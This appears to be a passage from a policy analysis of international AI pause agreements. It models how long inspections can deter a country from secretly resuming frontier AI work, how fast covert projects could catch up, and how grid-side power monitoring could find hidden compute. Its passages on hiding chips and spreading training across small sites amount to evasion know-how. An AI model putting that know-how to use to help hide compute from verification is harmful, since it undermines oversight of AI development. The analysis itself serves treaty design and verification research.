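speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, which is whatever the follower can copy or learn from the leader's work. Gan sets δ at 0.106, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. Diffusion at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower soon has little left to copy and needs 12 months to make up the six-month gap.

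If both countries stop under an agreement and the follower secretly starts again, the response window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of the follower's own research with each year of waiting. If the follower cheats at the outset, it catches up in 12 months. If it complies for a year first, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years it needs only 5.74 months. The leader's models have the same lead in all three cases. Inspectors who take ten months to uncover a secret programme would be quick enough if the follower cheated at the outset, but too slow if it cheated a year later.

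### What would deter a cheat

Gan then asks when a government would prefer to comply. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that advances secretly and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the country that waited receives 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

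p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

where p is the chance that inspectors catch the cheat within the response window. The condition holds if p is at least 32 per cent.

A shorter window makes that chance more expensive to achieve. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at a rate of m a month and the window is w months, then

p = 1 − e^(−mw)

so halving the window doubles the rate required. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than it gains from restraint, which is 1.5, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0.

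| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost exceeds the gain once the window falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for them.

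An agreement can postpone that date. If it requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this, mutual restraint becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under restraint by about a third, which keeps cooperation going until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start.

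### How far to trust the dates

The window for cooperation shrinks because compute grows, but the dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. Gan had no evidence for how much governments value survival and control, and also assumed the monitoring cost. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Small changes to these inputs shift the dates a lot. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

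Gan also keeps the leader's window for cheating constant at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and a leader wins decisively by secretly making 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement holds only until month 12.4.

Rivals of similar strength have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the assumed monitoring cost. If the two countries also had equal capability, whichever one cheated would take the lead immediately. An agreement could then work only if a small lead were not enough to win.

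During Plan A's pause, from 2035 to 2040, chips grow about 1.6-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. By a rough calculation, the window would shrink about a third as fast, so 18.9 months would become nearly five years. But under Plan A, most research is also published and chips are spread more evenly, so the two countries would probably be much closer than Gan's leader and follower.

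A 32 per cent standard may not be reassuring, because a secret advance would still succeed 68 per cent of the time and the agreement would rely on governments making the calculation correctly. Reducing that success rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would cost about three and a half times what each country gains from restraint.

The model also assumes that passing the leader's frozen frontier is valuable in itself. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

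Carlsmith questions a more basic assumption, that each country wants to cheat whenever the other complies. If building superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction and mutual restraint cuts that to 10 per cent, a government may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. Gan assumes a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone. Under Gan's payoffs, governments would only have to believe that risk was at least 34 per cent for a successful secret advance to be worth no more to them than restraint. They would then need reassurance that the other was complying, but no deterrent.

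But greater danger can also weaken deterrence, because a government may be too afraid of a race to restart one when it catches another party cheating. When Gan uses the takeoff model's much higher risks, the threat to restart isn't believable for the first 6.1 months. Safety research then makes a race safe enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation lasts only until month 10.4.

### How soon a small project could catch up

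Gan's cheat is a major power with a programme close to the frontier. Better algorithms could also bring a much smaller covert project within reach of a leader that has paused. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute required for a given capability halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings to make up the difference, or a little over two years. A project with a hundredth needs about 6.6, or four and a half years. In general, the time in years is

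t = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

where s is the project's share of the leader's compute and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. The estimates of g vary widely, and a sixfold gain cuts the two times to about 15 and 31 months.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10 per cent of the leader's compute | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 68 months | 136 months | 157 months |
| 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months | 61 months |
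| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months | 35 months |

The first row is closer to what might happen under a strict agreement. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses an assumption from earlier work that efficiency would improve by only 50 per cent a year under a regime like the MIRI draft. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow if a pause leaves fewer people working on capabilities and fewer chips for experiments, but he warns that AI systems doing research could speed it up.

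Estimates of how much a research ban would slow AI development are mostly guesswork. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects a ban to cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because investors would leave and most researchers would obey the law, but calls the figure speculative. Researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A secret team would have more trouble confirming that its ideas work at scale, because that takes many more chips and is easier to detect.

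Carlsmith's calculation assumes that the project's compute stays fixed. If smugglers or officials kept diverting the same share of a growing world stock, the hidden stock would grow too. If chips kept growing at their recent rate of 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, a project that began with 1 per cent of the leader's compute would match the paused frontier in about two years instead of four and a half. A project that began with 10 per cent would need about one year.

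### How large a hidden project could be

A member of the AI Futures Project's team estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute (the median estimate). The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, but that it may be that neither government would try. That amount would be a larger share of any single company's compute. If the leading company had used a tenth of the world's compute before the pause, the covert project would have 5 per cent as much and could catch up in a little under three years at Carlsmith's rate.

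The team's scenario gives the covert project chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts 20.2 million chips produced, of which investigators can trace 15.7 million to an owner. It estimates that they could also trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on what a covert project could use, since somebody would have to gather all of those chips in one place.

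A large training site would be hard to hide. Parshall calculates that training a model with 10^27 FLOP in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, the same as 26,000 American homes. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask that. A cheat could instead spread the training over hundreds of small sites, but even 16 chips with their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 households. Electricity companies have found loads like this before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at some 4,000 sites of similar size, by Parshall's estimate, and the local utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

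That still left some of the growers in business, and time matters more with AI. Parshall aims to uncover a covert run within about two years. That might be soon enough to find a project starting with 1 per cent of the leader's compute before it catches up, but Gan's follower could catch up within a year.

The AI Futures Project's team worries more about open collapse than secret projects. One member estimates a 50 per cent chance of breakdown or serious decline within ten years. Another estimates a chance of about 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes Plan A, or gets close enough to force the others to respond. Both figures are personal judgements. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, 50 per cent over ten years would mean about 13 per cent over two years and 29 per cent over five. In practice, the yearly risk would probably rise as the time available to respond shrank.

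### The shrinking ability to restrain AI

The same growth makes it harder to start an agreement later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would be able to. He describes several ways they could lose that ability and rates how hard each would be to undo. Governments can accept inspections they once refused, or reduce the political influence of AI companies. They would struggle to recover chips that had spread to many owners, and undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible.

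Barnett is most concerned about dangerous models, which include any that could largely automate AI research. A few chips are enough to run one, and the files for the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copies remained. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters running AI as well as large ones training it.

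Nobody knows when the point of no return will come, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep the chip industry concentrated in a few places, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. These steps would cost little now and wouldn't stop AI development, but they would do little to slow the build-up of computing power. The danger of losing control over chips and models is a reason not to wait for a late pause, even though researchers would have better models to study by then.

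### Shorter slowdowns or wider restrictions

People who accept that agreements weaken as capacity grows can respond by keeping them short. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if the limits tightened over time, but he doubts it could do so for decades. He also expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment research, so a short agreement might provide much of the benefit.

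A short enough pause needs very little monitoring. In Gan's example, if the pause lasts less than 12 months, the leader restarts on schedule before a cheating follower can catch up. But the more equal the rivals are, the shorter such a pause would have to be.

The end of a short agreement is also a problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new international organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. Developers who expected the agreement to expire could spend the last months preparing to expand. The paper would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Members could then respond before a country outside the agreement finished building. If that country already had suitable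 data centres used for other purposes, four months could be too long.

The alternative is to restrict both chips and research so that the agreement can last longer. Halting chip growth would stop compute from shrinking Gan's window, but a party that cheated could still use methods that had accumulated unused. Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to sustain any restraint for more than a few months.

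Research limits are also the hardest to verify. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated review of training code, but some are not ready to use. To be highly confident that no secret research was going on, governments might need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. International approval of new models could also help covert projects, because inspectors may need to see a country's most valuable methods to judge whether a model is safe, and those methods could leak.

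How long an agreement can safely last therefore depends on what it restricts. If a covert project starts with 1 per cent of the leader's compute, and chips and algorithms both keep growing at recent rates, the earlier calculations give a safe period of about two years. Freezing the hidden stock of chips extends that to about four and a half years, and also slowing algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year extends it to eleven. On these figures, a pause of about a year could work without limits on chip production, while a five-year pause would need limits on both chips and research. The safe periods would be shorter if the covert project could use existing AI models to do research that its own staff could not.
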